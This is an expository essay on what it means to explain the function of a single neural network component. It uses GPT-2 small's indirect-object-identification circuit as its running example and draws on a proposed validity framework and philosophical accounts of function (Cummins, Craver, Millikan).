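# What counts as explaining the function of a single neural network component

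## Network components and four kinds of claim about them

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a trained neural network computes its outputs. *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (Rai, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) describes it as an attempt to reverse-engineer the network's internal computations. These computations come from training rather than from a programmer, so researchers have to work out afterwards what they are, usually one component at a time. A component is any part of a network that a researcher picks out for study, such as a neuron, an attention head, or a learned feature (a pattern of activity across many neurons that a second network is trained to extract).

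Papers in the field often describe what such components do. One head "moves names", another "suppresses" repeated words, and a neuron "detects" French. These descriptions can rest on very different evidence. A researcher may know that a model fails without a certain head but not know what the head does.

### The parts of a transformer

Almost every large language model is a transformer. Researchers have often studied the internals of GPT-2 small, a transformer that OpenAI released in 2019. It has 12 layers, each with 12 attention heads and 3,072 neurons.

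A transformer takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers (768 of them in GPT-2 small). This vector is the start of the residual stream, the running vector at each token position that every layer reads from and adds to. Because layers only add to the stream, the final vector at a position is, apart from some constants, the sum of the starting vector and the contributions of all the heads and neurons. A researcher can therefore take one contribution out of the sum, swap it for another or measure it alone. Every layer also has access to the output of all earlier layers, so the order of the layers alone does not show which components use the output of which others.

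A neuron takes a weighted sum of the numbers in the residual stream at one position and passes it through a nonlinearity, a fixed curve that in its simplest form turns negative sums into zero and leaves positive ones alone. The result is the neuron's activation. The neuron then adds a fixed vector of its own to the stream, scaled by that activation. With x for the residual stream, the contribution is

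φ(w_in · x + b) × w_out

where φ is the nonlinearity, and training sets the weights w_in and w_out and the constant b. One can describe a neuron from either end, by what makes it active or by what it adds when it is.

Neurons work on one position at a time. Attention heads carry information between positions, and each head has two parts. The QK part (for query and key) settles where the head looks. It computes a query vector at the current position i and a key vector at every position j up to and including i, takes the dot product of the query with each key, and turns the scores into weights a_ij that add up to 1. These weights are the head's attention pattern. The OV part (for output and value) settles what the head writes. It multiplies the vector at each position by a fixed matrix, W_OV, and adds the weighted total to the stream at position i:

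Σ_j a_ij W_OV x_j

Two heads can have identical attention patterns and opposite effects. A head copies if its W_OV turns the vector for "Mary" into one that makes "Mary" more likely as the next word. If the sign of W_OV were reversed, the head would suppress "Mary" instead. Researchers number heads by layer and position, counting from zero, so head 9.9 (or L9H9) is the tenth head of the tenth layer.

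At the end, the model takes the dot product of the final vector with a stored vector for each token in its vocabulary. Each result is a logit, the score of a candidate next token before the model turns scores into probabilities. The difference between two tokens' logits equals the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities, so it is a convenient measure of how much more likely the model makes one token than the other.

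### Three ways to measure a component

Much of the evidence in this literature comes from a single task, indirect object identification (IOI). *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) gives the example "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to", which the model should continue with "Mary". GPT-2 small gets this right about 80% of the time. In *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022), Kevin Wang and colleagues traced the behaviour to a circuit, a set of connected components. *Every Component Is a Lookup* (2026) reports that the circuit has 26 heads. Three are "name movers", which copy a name to the output, and four are "S-inhibition heads", which suppress the repeated name.

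Ablation is the crudest method. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) defines it as replacing activations with reference values, which may be zero, an average over many inputs, or the values from another input. The resulting loss in performance shows how much the behaviour depended on the component.

Activation patching compares two runs. In *Shared Circuits for Shared Grammar* (2026), a study of verb agreement, the "clean" and "corrupted" prompts differ in the subject pronoun and in the verb ending that should follow. The experimenters copy one head's output from the clean run into the corrupted one and check whether the model's preference for the clean verb form returns. If it does, that head's output carried some of the relevant difference. However, *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims* (2026) points out that a patch can take effect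 through dormant or parallel pathways, so a measurable effect does not show that the model ordinarily relies on the pathway that produced it.

Direct logit attribution does not change the model. Since the final vector is a sum, one can take a single head's contribution, rescale it as the model rescales the whole sum, and compute its dot product with the stored vector for "Mary". This dot product is the amount the head adds directly to Mary's logit, excluding any effect it has through later components.

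### Four questions about one head

Imagine a head that copies names, and a researcher who does not yet know that it does.

The obvious first step is to find which components the behaviour depends on. The researcher ablates heads one at a time and finds that ablating one of them halves the logit difference between "Mary" and "John". The resulting location claim, that the behaviour depends on this head, would be just as true if the head lowered John's logit or only supplied something that a later head needed.

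Suppose an earlier head marks names that have occurred twice. A researcher disturbs only the route from that head to the copying head, and the copying head now attends to "John" as often as to "Mary". This supports a wiring claim, which is a claim that one component passes information to another along a particular path. A full diagram of such paths would still not show whether the later head copies the name it attends to or suppresses it.

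An activation claim describes when the head is active. A head's attention weights always add up to 1, so a researcher has to define "active", and could do so by where the attention goes or by the size of the vector the head adds. Suppose that over ten thousand news articles, the head puts most of its attention on a person's name at 8% of positions, nearly always after a verb like "gave" or "told". This claim holds for news articles but might fail for computer code. It would also be true of a head with the sign of W_OV reversed, which would do the opposite job.

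The last question is how the head turns its input into its output. A functional claim might be that the head attends to the name that has occurred only once and adds a vector that raises that name's logit in proportion to the attention weight. This description covers both how the head selects a name and what it writes. It can also be used to predict the head's effect on untested sentences. If "Priya" replaces "Mary", for example, Priya's logit should rise by a calculable amount.

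### The Mechanistic Validity framework

This four-way division comes from Mechanistic Validity, a website that sets standards for judging claims of the form "component C implements computation T in model M". Its home page lists no author or accompanying paper, and its dated pages are marked May 2026. This is one proposal, and nothing suggests that the field has adopted it.

Mechanistic Validity's names for the four kinds are topographic (location), connectomic (wiring), activation-statistical and functional. Most of them come from the study of brains. A connectome is a wiring diagram of a nervous system, and the site's *Implementational Mode* page on wiring cites a 2005 paper by Olaf Sporns and colleagues that proposed one for humans. For activation claims, its page on statistics cites a 1962 paper by David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel, who recorded how cells in the visual system respond to different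 stimuli. The functional kind comes from philosophy, in particular Robert Cummins's and Carl Craver's accounts of what a part contributes to a system.

This division is part of a larger framework in which the site distinguishes five types of validity: construct (whether the supposed mechanism is a coherent thing), internal (whether the evidence shows that it causes the behaviour), external (whether the finding carries over to other interventions, inputs and models), measurement (whether the instruments are reliable) and interpretive (whether what is said about the mechanism goes further than the evidence). Mechanistic Validity's *The Five Validity Types* traces the first four to work on experimental design in the social sciences. Rather than an overall score, each claim gets one of five verdicts, which from weakest to strongest are "proposed", "causally suggestive", "mechanistically supported",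 "triangulated" and "validated". Even the IOI circuit, which the site calls the most thoroughly analysed in the field, gets only "causally suggestive", though it is close to "mechanistically supported".

The most important rule is that evidence for a weaker kind of claim does not support a stronger kind without further evidence specific to the stronger one. According to the Mechanistic Validity page on functional claims, if ablating a head cuts IOI performance by 40%, this is a finding about location only. Calling the head a "name mover" is a hypothesis about its function. Mechanistic Validity's *Design Principles* adds that "functional" and "topographic" describe claims rather than experiments, and that presenting evidence for a weaker claim as support for a stronger one is the most common misuse of evidence in the field. *An Inner Interpretability Framework for AI Inspired by Lessons from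 Cognitive Neuroscience* (2024) independently found that many studies treat finding the components with a causal effect as a complete mechanistic explanation, and found the same habit in brain research.

The ranking of the four kinds of claim seems fair only in the loose sense that a functional claim says the most about the component itself and is probably the hardest to establish. The Mechanistic Validity page that defines the kinds puts functional claims above wiring claims and wiring claims above location claims, on the ground that each makes "strictly more commitments about the target system". It leaves out activation claims, which their own page places somewhere between location and function. Taken literally, the ranking cannot be right, because a functional claim does not contain the other three. A researcher could establish from W_OV and the attention pattern that a head copies names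 without knowing which earlier heads feed it or checking whether any behaviour depends on it.

Mechanistic Validity's worked examples need more caution than its definitions. Its *Implementational Mode* page on location lists ten heads that matter for IOI but omits head 10.0, which its *Case Study* of IOI counts among the three name movers. The page on wiring lists five S-inhibition heads. The case study lists three, one of which (7.9) is not among the five, and *Every Component Is a Lookup* counts four in Wang and colleagues' circuit.

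A worse discrepancy concerns the diagram's arrow from the heads that detect a duplicate name to the S-inhibition heads. The wiring page says that patching along this path confirmed the connection. According to the case study, nobody patched it directly, and the connection was inferred from layer order, which the wiring page rules out as evidence. The two pages also leave unclear which half of the receiving heads is involved. The wiring page cites a measure of the QK part as support, but *Every Component Is a Lookup*, in its summary of Wang and colleagues' paper, says the signal enters the S-inhibition heads through their values, which belong to the OV part. These discrepancies don't affect the four definitions, which do not depend on the examples, but they make the site a poor authority on which heads do what in GPT-2 small.

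The Mechanistic Validity site uses inconsistent labels for kinds of description. Its taxonomy page lists seven, including "architectural" and "transportable", but these do not match the seven on the page that defines the kinds. A third page, *How to Audit a Claim*, uses another set of five.

### Marr's three levels

The four kinds of claim subdivide one level of an older scheme. In his 1982 book *Vision*, David Marr argued that one can analyse an information-processing system at three levels. The computational level covers what the system computes and why that is the right thing to compute. The algorithmic level covers the procedure and the representations it works on. The implementation level covers the physical parts that carry out the procedure.

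In a computational account of the IOI task, the model identifies which name is the indirect object. The account would also explain why this is a self-contained problem within the larger task of predicting English. In an algorithmic account, the model marks the repeated name, suppresses it and copies the remaining one. Mechanistic Validity's *The Mechanistic Interpretability Lens* places all four kinds of claim about components below both of these accounts, at the implementation level.

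Claims about a component's location and wiring unsurprisingly belong to Marr's implementation level. Functional claims belong there less obviously, because "copies the name it attends to" sounds like a step in a procedure. But Bechtel and Shagrir (2015) describe the implementation level as specifying both parts and their operations, such as one neuron exciting or inhibiting another. On that reading, claims about what a single part does also belong to the implementation level.

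In the framework, an account is algorithmic when it combines the wiring and the operations and shows that they suffice for the behaviour. Mechanistic Validity's *Algorithmic Mode* gives an example of an account that falls short, in which duplicate-token heads fire, then S-inhibition heads, then name movers. Every transformer runs its layers in order, so this sequence describes only the architecture. An algorithmic account also needs an operation for each step and evidence that each later step uses the earlier one's output, and the procedure has to reproduce the behaviour when the rest of the model is ablated.

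The third demand is hard to meet because whether a circuit suffices depends on what replaces the rest of the model. By the site's account, the 26 IOI heads alone recover 87% of the full model's logit difference when experimenters replace everything else with averages, but less than 50% under other ablation methods. The site is also inconsistent about what evidence is needed. Mechanistic Validity's *Interpretive Validity* requires a different test for algorithmic claims, in which the experimenter swaps the value of a hypothesised variable between two runs and checks that the output changes as the algorithm predicts. Mechanistic Validity's *Case Study* of heads that suppress copying accepts the claim as algorithmic while noting that no full test in isolation exists, so this verdict looks premature by the site's own criteria.

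The borders between levels are not sharp. The essay *three levels for large language model cognition* concludes that Marr's scheme is useful for language models but "a leaky abstraction". For example, the copying head's operation is an implementation detail relative to the IOI task, but a small algorithm, with queries, keys, scores and a weighted sum, relative to the head's own weights.

The word "function" can also cause confusion because cognitive scientists often use it for Marr's top level, meaning what the whole system does and why. In a functional claim about a component, the function belongs to the component itself. For example, GPT-2 small identifies indirect objects, though quite possibly no single head in it does so.

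## What philosophers mean by the function of a part

A heart pumps blood, makes a thumping noise, gives off heat and takes up room in the chest, but biologists call only the pumping its function. Philosophers of science have argued for decades about why. The same question arises for attention heads, because each head has many effects on a model and researchers single out one or two of them as its function.

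Around 1960, Carl Hempel and Ernest Nagel treated a part's function as an explanation of why the part is there. On Nagel's version, vertebrates must have hearts because they could not circulate blood without them. Cummins objected in *Functional Analysis* (1975) that artificial pumps have kept vertebrates alive. Adding "under normal circumstances" does not solve the problem, because the function of a person's left kidney is to remove waste from the blood, yet anyone with a healthy right kidney can do without it. Ablation can lead to a similar mistake. If two attention heads do the same job, removing either one may change nothing, but it does not follow that neither has a function.

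Cummins concluded that Hempel and Nagel had picked the wrong thing to explain. What a heart does can help explain what the animal can do, but not why the heart is there.

### Cummins's definition

Cummins treats a capacity as a kind of disposition, which is something a thing would do in the right conditions. Sugar, for example, would dissolve if put in water. A general law can sometimes explain a disposition. A cork held under water rises when released because the upward force on it, which equals the weight of the water it displaces, is greater than its own weight. This explanation does not depend on how the cork's parts work together.

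The other way is what Cummins calls the analytical strategy. The investigator breaks a capacity down into simpler capacities, which may belong to the thing itself or to its parts, and shows that exercising them in an organised way amounts to exercising the original one. A flow chart must be able to show this organisation. On an assembly line, each worker or machine completes one task, and completing the tasks in a certain order makes the product. A worker may also be able to whistle, but the worker's function on the line is whatever ability is needed to explain how the line makes the product. If the line makes several products, a skill that is irrelevant to one may be the worker's function with respect to another.

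Cummins turns this into a definition. Let s be a system that can ψ, let x be a part of it, and let A be an analysis of how s manages to ψ. Then x functions as a φ in s, relative to A, if and only if

1. x is able to φ in s, and
2. A is an appropriate and adequate account of s's capacity to ψ, and part of that account is that x can φ.

For example, x might be a copying head in GPT-2 small, ψ the capacity to complete "John gave a drink to" with the right name, and φ copying the name that the head attends to. Copying names is the head's function relative to an analysis in which the model marks the repeated name, steers attention away from it and copies the remaining name. Philosophers often call this kind of function a role function.

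Claims about heads often fail to meet two requirements of the definition. They must specify which capacity ψ of the model is being analyzed, because a head has a function in Cummins's sense only relative to such a capacity, and they must be backed by an analysis of that capacity. Showing that the head can copy names satisfies only condition 1, not condition 2.

### Heart sounds and the three conditions

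Cummins's account depends heavily on the words "appropriate and adequate", which he tests with a deliberately silly analysis. Each part of the circulatory system makes its own sound, and together these sounds make up the characteristic noise of a mammal's circulation. The heartbeat makes the noise throb, and because the heart can beat at different rates, the tempo can vary. This is all presumably true, and it has the form of an analysis, so it seems to follow that the heart functions as a maker of throbbing noises.

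Cummins answers that analyses differ in how much they explain. An analysis is more interesting to the extent that the parts' capacities are less sophisticated than the whole's and different in type, and that the organisation connecting the parts is complex. The last condition goes with the other two, because simple parts need a lot of organisation to produce a sophisticated capacity of a different type. In the heart-sounds case, the capacities hardly differ, since the parts and the whole all make noises. At the other extreme is a computer, which can solve logic problems even though its parts do little more than store ones and zeros.

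Direct logit attribution alone gives an analysis uncomfortably close to the heart-sounds one, because each head supplies a little of the rise in Mary's logit that the whole model produces, and these contributions are simply added together. The account in terms of marking, steering and copying does much better, since none of those operations itself identifies an indirect object.

Cummins admits that there is no sharp line here, and writes that talk of functions makes "less and less sense" as organisation matters less. He also allows that heart sounds could have a function relative to some better analysis, such as one that explains a psychological response to the sound.

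### Craver on organisation

Craver (2001), in *Role Functions, Mechanisms, and Hierarchy*, accepts most of this but objects that Cummins never explains what "organised", "less sophisticated" or "different in type" means. The three conditions are symptoms of a good analysis and do not explain what makes it good. Craver proposes restricting the systems to mechanisms, which consist of entities and their activities, organised so that they regularly lead from some starting condition to some end condition.

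To explain the organisation, Craver borrows William Wimsatt's criteria for a mere aggregate and applies them to a glass of gin. Stirring the gin doesn't change its volume, and pouring or sipping changes the volume only in amount. No portion of gin helps or hinders another in having a volume. The circulatory system meets none of these criteria. A kidney cannot take over from a heart, and one can add or remove parts only with great care. The parts of a mechanism are actively organised, meaning that they affect one another in ways that depend on where they are and when they act. The heart has to sit between the right vessels and match them in size, and blood has to pass through the lungs before it goes to the rest of the body.

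A transformer is partly like the gin. The contributions to the final vector add up in any order, and exchanging two heads in the same layer, along with their weights, wouldn't change the model's output. Exchanging heads between layers can change it. If a name mover were in layer 2 instead of layer 9, it would run before the S-inhibition heads had written anything, so nothing would steer it away from the repeated name. Layers and token positions matter in a transformer as anatomy and timing do in the body.

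For Craver, giving a part a role means saying how it fits into this organisation, so evidence that the part is in the wrong place, or acts too late or too slowly, rules out that role. A role can be described only as precisely as the organisation around it, and Craver warns that box-and-arrow diagrams are often too sketchy to show how anything could fill the boxes.

### Three descriptions of one activity

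Craver then separates three ways of describing what a part does. A contextual description gives the part's contribution to a larger mechanism. An isolated description covers only what the part does by itself, across its own boundary. A constitutive description gives the smaller parts and activities that make up what the part does. Craver insists that these are three perspectives on a single activity, and that they don't correspond to three layers in nature.

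A description of what a part does can include more or less of its context. Craver gives four descriptions of what the heart does, three of them contextual, and we can construct a matching series for a copying head.

| Kind of description | Heart | Copying head |
|---|---|---|
| Contextual | distributes oxygen and calories to the body | helps the model name the indirect object |
| Contextual | pumps blood through the circulatory system | brings the unrepeated name to the last position |
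| Contextual | expels blood | raises the logit of the name it attends to |
| Isolated | contracts | adds Σ_j a_ij W_OV x_j to the stream at position i |
| Constitutive | muscle cells contract in an organised way | the weights give names matching keys, and W_OV turns each name's vector towards that name's output vector |

The heart cannot distribute oxygen if there is none, circulate blood without suitable vessels, or expel blood without blood, but Craver notes that it can contract without any of these. Similarly, the attention head cannot help to name an indirect object unless the sentence has one, and it cannot move the unrepeated name to the last position unless earlier heads have marked the repeated one.

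The third row is of particular interest for interpretability. "Raises the logit of the name it attends to" describes more than the head, although it seems to describe only the head, because the logit also depends on the name's stored vector, which is not part of the head. A strictly isolated description mentions only the vectors coming in and the vector going out. The formula for that is true of every attention head in the model, so it becomes informative only when one adds what the weights a_ij and the matrix W_OV do for a particular range of inputs. In practice, researchers describe a head partly in terms of things outside it.

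Craver's isolated perspective describes a part by the relation between its inputs and outputs at the points where it meets its neighbours. A claim about a component's input-output transformation is therefore an isolated description. It leaves out what the transformation contributes to the model and how the weights carry it out. This is easy to miss because a label like "name mover" suggests a role in a larger process, while the evidence for it may concern only the attention head.

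Isolation also takes some judgement. The heart interacts with the rest of the body in many ways, and only some of them matter for circulation. An attention head's output changes the length of the residual stream vector as well as its direction, which affects how the model later rescales the whole vector. Someone studying name copying will usually treat this as a side effect, like the heart's warmth. For another capacity of the model, it could be the main effect.

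The three descriptions depend on one another in research. Craver's slogan for using them together is "Up for roles, down for mechanisms". An isolated description identifies what a constitutive one has to explain, since nobody can look for the mechanism of contraction before knowing that the heart contracts.

### An ambiguity in "function"

Craver uses these distinctions to identify an ambiguity in Cummins's account. Cummins writes that to give something a function is to ascribe a capacity to it, one "singled out by its role" in an analysis of the system that contains it. The function could be the capacity, which one can describe in isolation and which the role merely picks out, or it could be the role itself.

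Someone can know that a spark plug produces sparks without knowing what the sparks are for in an engine. They can also know that some part must ignite the fuel without knowing how that part does it. Similarly, someone can know that a functional claim about an attention head is true without knowing whether a location claim about it is true, and vice versa.

Cummins's formal definition is closer to the capacity reading, because it treats φ, what x does, as the function and uses the analysis only to justify calling it one. Craver finds the ambiguity in the informal summary and does not choose between the readings. He thinks a complete description of a part's role has to include both. That seems right for neural networks too, so two researchers can agree on every fact about an attention head and still disagree about its "function".

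### Dirt in a pipe

The most common objection to Cummins's definition is that it gives functions to too many things. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Role Theories of Functional Explanation* reports an example from Paul Griffiths, in which a bit of dirt lodges in a pipe and happens to work as a one-way valve. The dirt contributes to the pipe's capacity to control the flow of liquid, so by this definition it appears to have a function, although most people would say it has none.

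Cummins can reply that the analysis is uninteresting because blocking liquid is not much simpler than controlling its flow, nor is it different in kind, and the pipe has almost no organisation. Critics find this reply vague, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Under Paul Davies's stricter rule, a part's effect counts as a function only if it contributes to a capacity of a system with a hierarchy of organised levels. The heartbeat makes the breastbone vibrate, but this is not a function of the heart because the vibration does not contribute to circulation or any related capacity.

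Neither reply solves the problem for a language model. A model has a capacity for every regularity in its output, including ones nobody would think to name, such as a slight preference for "Mary" over "Maria" after a comma. Given enough heads and enough such capacities, every head contributes to something, and the network around it is highly organised. It is better to accept that every head has a function and require researchers to state the capacity it contributes to. The claim that "head 9.9 copies names, and this is part of how the model completes sentences of this form" is much more informative than "head 9.9 has a function", because it can be wrong in several ways.

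### Functions and history

Other philosophers think Cummins discarded what makes something a function. In a 1973 article, Larry Wright proposed that the heart's function is to pump blood because its pumping, not its noise, explains why the heart is there. Godfrey-Smith (1993), in *Functions*, credits Wright's article with reorienting the debate.

Millikan's *In Defense of Proper Functions* (1989) gives the best-known version. Roughly, an item's "proper function" is F if the item is a copy of earlier items that did F and exists partly because they did F. An organ's proper function is what it did in the animal's ancestors that helped spread the genes for that organ. An item can also derive its function from whatever produced it, if the producer has a function that it normally fulfils by making such items.

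This account explains how a broken part can still have a function. A diseased heart that cannot pump still has the function of pumping, and a can opener that cannot open cans is still a can opener. On Cummins's definition, a part functions as a φ only if it can φ, so the broken can opener has lost its function. Craver answers that we recognise a broken part as one of its type by its position, shape and connections, and that its function comes from what parts of that type generally do. This works for kidneys but is harder to apply to attention heads. If someone trained GPT-2 small again from a different random start, we would have no reason to expect head 9.9 to do what it does now, so we cannot tell its type from its position.

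Millikan's own example of an accidental double shows a drawback of the historical account. Suppose molecules came together by chance to form an exact copy of a living person. The copy's heart would pump blood, but pumping would not be its proper function, because the heart would have no ancestors. Millikan accepts this and compares the double's heart to fool's gold. But the missing history makes no difference to an explanation of how the double's circulation works.

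Millikan thinks that she and Cummins are analysing different things. In her view, he explains what it is for something to function *as* a pump, and she explains what it is for something to have pumping as a purpose. Clouds, for example, function as rain producers in the water cycle but have no purpose. Peter Godfrey-Smith concludes that both notions are legitimate, with Cummins's causal notion suited to physiology and Millikan's historical one to evolutionary biology.

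### Whether training supplies a history

Trained networks are an awkward case for the historical account. Nobody designed the copying head, but it did not appear by chance either. During training, gradient descent calculates how a small change to each weight would affect the model's prediction error on some examples, then adjusts all the weights slightly to reduce that error. Repeating this many thousands of times turns random weights into heads that copy names.

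*Mechanistic Hierarchy Realism and Function Perspectivalism* describes Justin Garson's broad version of the historical account, in which a part can also get its function from selective processes other than evolution, including learning, synaptic pruning and technological design. If learning can give a neural connection in a brain its function, it can presumably do the same in an artificial network.

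Gradient descent fits the historical account better than evolution does in one respect. Cummins argued that natural selection cannot explain why an organism has a given part, because mutations arise regardless of what the part does and selection only removes some of the resulting organisms. His example is the contractile vacuole, which expels excess water from single-celled organisms in fresh water but also occurs in marine species, which tend to lose water instead. Millikan can answer that a part's past performance still helped its genes to spread. The objection hardly applies to gradient descent, because a weight's effect on the error determines how that weight changes.

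The fit is weaker in other respects. Training a single network doesn't involve a population of competing heads, some of which survive and leave copies. The gradient measures how a slight change to a weight would affect the loss, not what the head has done well in the past. Each version of the network could perhaps count as a modified copy of the previous one, but that uses "copy" much more broadly than usual.

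Millikan's derived functions make it easier to assign a function to the network as a whole. People built the training procedure to produce networks that predict text, so predicting text is plausibly a derived function of the resulting network. It does not follow that any particular head has the function of copying names. Training reduces the average error over a wide variety of text, of which sentences about John giving Mary a drink are a very small part, and a head might have its present weights for an entirely different reason. Finding out would require the history of training, but OpenAI published GPT-2's final weights without the text used to train it.

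So training probably supplies the right general kind of history, though a vague one. We can say what a head does in the finished model without first establishing that history. A head that copied names because of its random starting weights would have the same effect on the output as one that training had shaped to copy them, and an explanation of that output could cite either.

### Functions, interests and levels

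If a function is relative to the capacity being analyzed, and the investigator chooses that capacity, then functions depend partly on the investigator. Craver accepts this. Making glub-blub noises seems a reasonable function for the heart if one thinks of a doctor with a stethoscope, though it otherwise looks absurd. Explanations that cite a part's role always rely on shared assumptions about which capacities are worth explaining. In a 2013 paper, Craver went further and held that, strictly speaking, the world contains only causal relations and no true functions.

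Craver holds that functions are relative to a perspective, but he also treats the levels of a mechanism, such as muscle cells inside hearts inside circulatory systems, as a real structure. *Mechanistic Hierarchy Realism and Function Perspectivalism* argues that these views are incompatible, because one must assign functions to establish the levels. Dewhurst and Isaac (2021), in *The Ups and Downs of Mechanism Realism*, develop the point with a grandfather clock. One could divide the clock into gears, weights, a face and a cabinet, but also into left and right halves, or into wood and metal. The first division seems natural only because we assume the clock is for telling the time. If it were used as a doorstop, other properties would matter.

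Their main example comes from neuroscience. In the textbook account, one neuron makes another fire by releasing chemicals across a synapse. Mechanists generally allow causes only between things on the same level, so the two neurons share a level. But groups of neurons also generate an electric field together, and the field can influence when a single neuron fires, which is called ephaptic coupling. The field acts on the target neuron, so those two share a level, and the neurons that make up the field are one level down. A neuron that both signals to its neighbour and contributes to the field is therefore on the same level as the neighbour and also below it.

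Neuroscientists still dispute how much ephaptic coupling matters in a healthy brain, and someone could reject the rule that causes stay within a level. But a transformer contains a rough parallel to the example. An earlier head can write something into the residual stream that a later head reads, which looks like one part signalling to another. The earlier head also helps to determine the overall size of the residual stream vector, to which every component contributes, and the model divides the vector by a measure of that size before the later head reads it. One analysis treats the two heads as neighbours at the same level, while the other treats the earlier head as part of a whole that affects the later head, even though the numbers in the model are the same in both.

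How much this threatens functional claims depends on what one wants from them. The crosscutting hierarchies that Dewhurst and Isaac construct have the same apparent causal structure, but there is no unique answer to which parts are on which level. Similarly, a researcher's interests determine whether name copying is worth explaining and whether to treat a head or a group of heads as the unit, but not whether the logit for "Priya" rises when the head attends to that name.

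### Does a functional analysis explain by itself?

Cummins allowed the simpler capacities in an analysis to belong to the whole system rather than to any identified part. This leaves open whether an account such as the one of marking, steering and copying would explain how the model does the task if nobody had found heads corresponding to the three steps, or whether an explanation would still be needed.

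Gualtiero Piccinini and Carl Craver took the second position in a 2011 paper. Piccinini summarizes the argument in the post *Functional Analyses as Mechanism Sketches*, where he says that functional analyses are "elliptical mechanistic explanations", meaning that they describe a mechanism but leave out some of its structure. Filling in the missing parts turns the sketch into a full mechanistic explanation, so psychology does not have a kind of explanation separate from neuroscience.

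Weiskopf, in *Models and mechanisms in psychological explanation*, defends the independence of functional analysis. One of his examples, from Cummins, is an afterimage that seems to shrink as one walks towards the wall it appears on. Cummins analyses this into several abilities: telling whether an object is present, registering its distance and the size of its retinal image, and working out an apparent size from them. These are all abilities of the person, and the analysis names no part of the brain.

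Mechanists worry that an analysis that doesn't identify parts can only show how a system might work. Weiskopf answers that such an analysis can still be tested. If we explain a child's ability to do long division by the abilities to copy numbers, multiply and add, we can check separately whether the child has those abilities, and we may find that the child divides in some other way. Evidence can show that a system actually works as the analysis describes, and that evidence need not concern parts. The analysis can also support claims about what would have happened in other circumstances, which is a large part of what people want from an explanation. *Explanatory Autonomy of Cognitive Models* (2020) adds that psychological and neuroscientific models use different basic concepts and methods, so one may not fit into the other.

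Some of the disagreement is about standards. *Psychology and Neuroscience. The Distinctness Question* objects that Piccinini and Craver support a claim about what functional analyses are with considerations about what they ought to be. Rumana (2025), in *Revisiting the Mechanism Sketch Argument*, tries to narrow the disagreement by asking what exactly one wants to explain. In a 1969 memory experiment, Saul Sternberg showed people a list of numbers and then asked whether a test number had been on it. They took as long to say yes as to say no, which suggests that they checked the whole list even after finding a match. This explains why "yes" was no faster than "no", and adding details about brain regions would not improve the explanation. But if the question is how one person came to give one answer on one occasion, everything that made a difference is relevant, including the parts.

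Rumana's distinction applies well to language models. Two models might both mark, steer and copy using quite different heads, and the heads could be a distraction in a general claim about how such models handle these sentences. But an explanation of why GPT-2 small produced "Mary" on a particular run has to include the heads. Rumana thinks the remaining dispute depends on whether a task exists independently of the mechanism that performs it. Indirect object identification arguably does, since researchers define it by a type of sentence and a correct answer before they look inside any model.

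The dispute matters less than it might seem for a claim about a single component, because such a claim has already named a part. Craver's standards still apply to the claim's vocabulary. Weiskopf reports Craver's warning that filler terms such as "control", "regulate" and "process" mark places where an explanation is still missing. Saying that an attention head "handles" names or "processes" syntax is a sketch of an explanation by anyone's standard.

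### Naming the mathematical function

The philosopher Frances Egan has proposed a kind of explanation that does not fit neatly on either side. In *Function-Theoretic Explanation and the Search for Neural Mechanisms* (2017), she argues that we can explain something about a system by identifying the mathematical function, such as addition, that it computes. Her standard example is Marr's theory of early vision, in which cells near the start of the visual system apply a particular smoothing and differentiating filter to the pattern of light on the retina. Mathematicians understood that filter independently of vision. Since sharp changes in brightness usually fall at the edges of objects, we can see why computing the filter would help an animal find edges.

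Egan's explanation doesn't mention the cells' parts or any sequence of steps. It also separates the function from its use. The filter would be the same in a world where changes in brightness had nothing to do with edges, but it wouldn't help to find edges there. This comes close to Craver's isolated description, with the environment supplying the context.

Whether stating an attention head's function explains anything about the head depends on how specific the function is. Every head computes a weighted sum of transformed vectors, so saying that head 9.9 does this explains nothing particular to that head. If we can treat its output as the result of a simpler function that we already understand, such as "return the name at the attended position", we can predict its output for names nobody has tried and see why a model that had to repeat names would benefit from such a head. We still do not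 know how the weights compute this function or whether the model uses the result.

### From brains to neural networks

Since 2024 several philosophers have applied the mechanistic account directly to artificial networks. In *Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability* (2024), Lena Kästner and Barnaby Crook criticize explainable AI, the wider field that tries to make AI systems understandable. They say its methods tend to explain one output or one aspect of a system at a time, leaving it unclear how the system works as a whole. Kästner and Crook recommend the coordinated strategies that life scientists use to discover mechanisms, and argue that society needs to understand whole systems for purposes such as safety. In Craver's terms, they want more contextual description.

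Marcin Rabiza's *A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI* (2024) divides the work of explaining a network into decomposition, localisation and recomposition. The researcher splits the network into functionally relevant parts, which may be neurons, layers, circuits or patterns of activation, works out what each part does, and puts them back together to see whether they account for the behaviour. Recomposition is especially important because it shows whether an isolated description of an attention head, however accurate, is relevant to what the model does.

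There are other ways to explain a network, such as topological explanation, which appeals to the overall pattern of connections rather than to what the parts do. The mechanistic approach does not itself settle what the parts are. In *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025), Iwan Williams and colleagues argue that interpretability researchers need philosophers as continuing partners in clarifying such concepts, and they discuss how to divide a network into components as one of several open problems. A heart has a visible boundary, and an attention head has one that engineers defined. A learned feature has only the boundary that a second network gives it, so anyone describing it in isolation first has to defend the claim that it is a part.

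## Claims about where a behaviour depends on a component

Once researchers have decided what counts as a part of a network, the easiest claim to support is usually that some behaviour depends on a given part (a location claim).

### The claim and its controls

Let m(M) be a model's score on some metric, such as its average logit difference between the right and the wrong name, and let m(M∖c) be its score after ablation of component c. The effect of c is

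Δ(c) = m(M) − m(M∖c)

To make a location claim, a researcher names a set of components C and asserts that Δ(c) exceeds some threshold for every c in C and is close to zero for comparable components outside C, such as other heads in the same layer. The comparison is necessary because removing almost any part of a network may do some damage.

This definition follows Mechanistic Validity, which adds practical conditions. The effect should appear under at least two methods of ablation, and researchers should name their search procedure, because different procedures can return different sets of components for the same behaviour. High activity is not evidence that a behaviour depends on a component, since a head can be very active during a task that the model could do without that head.

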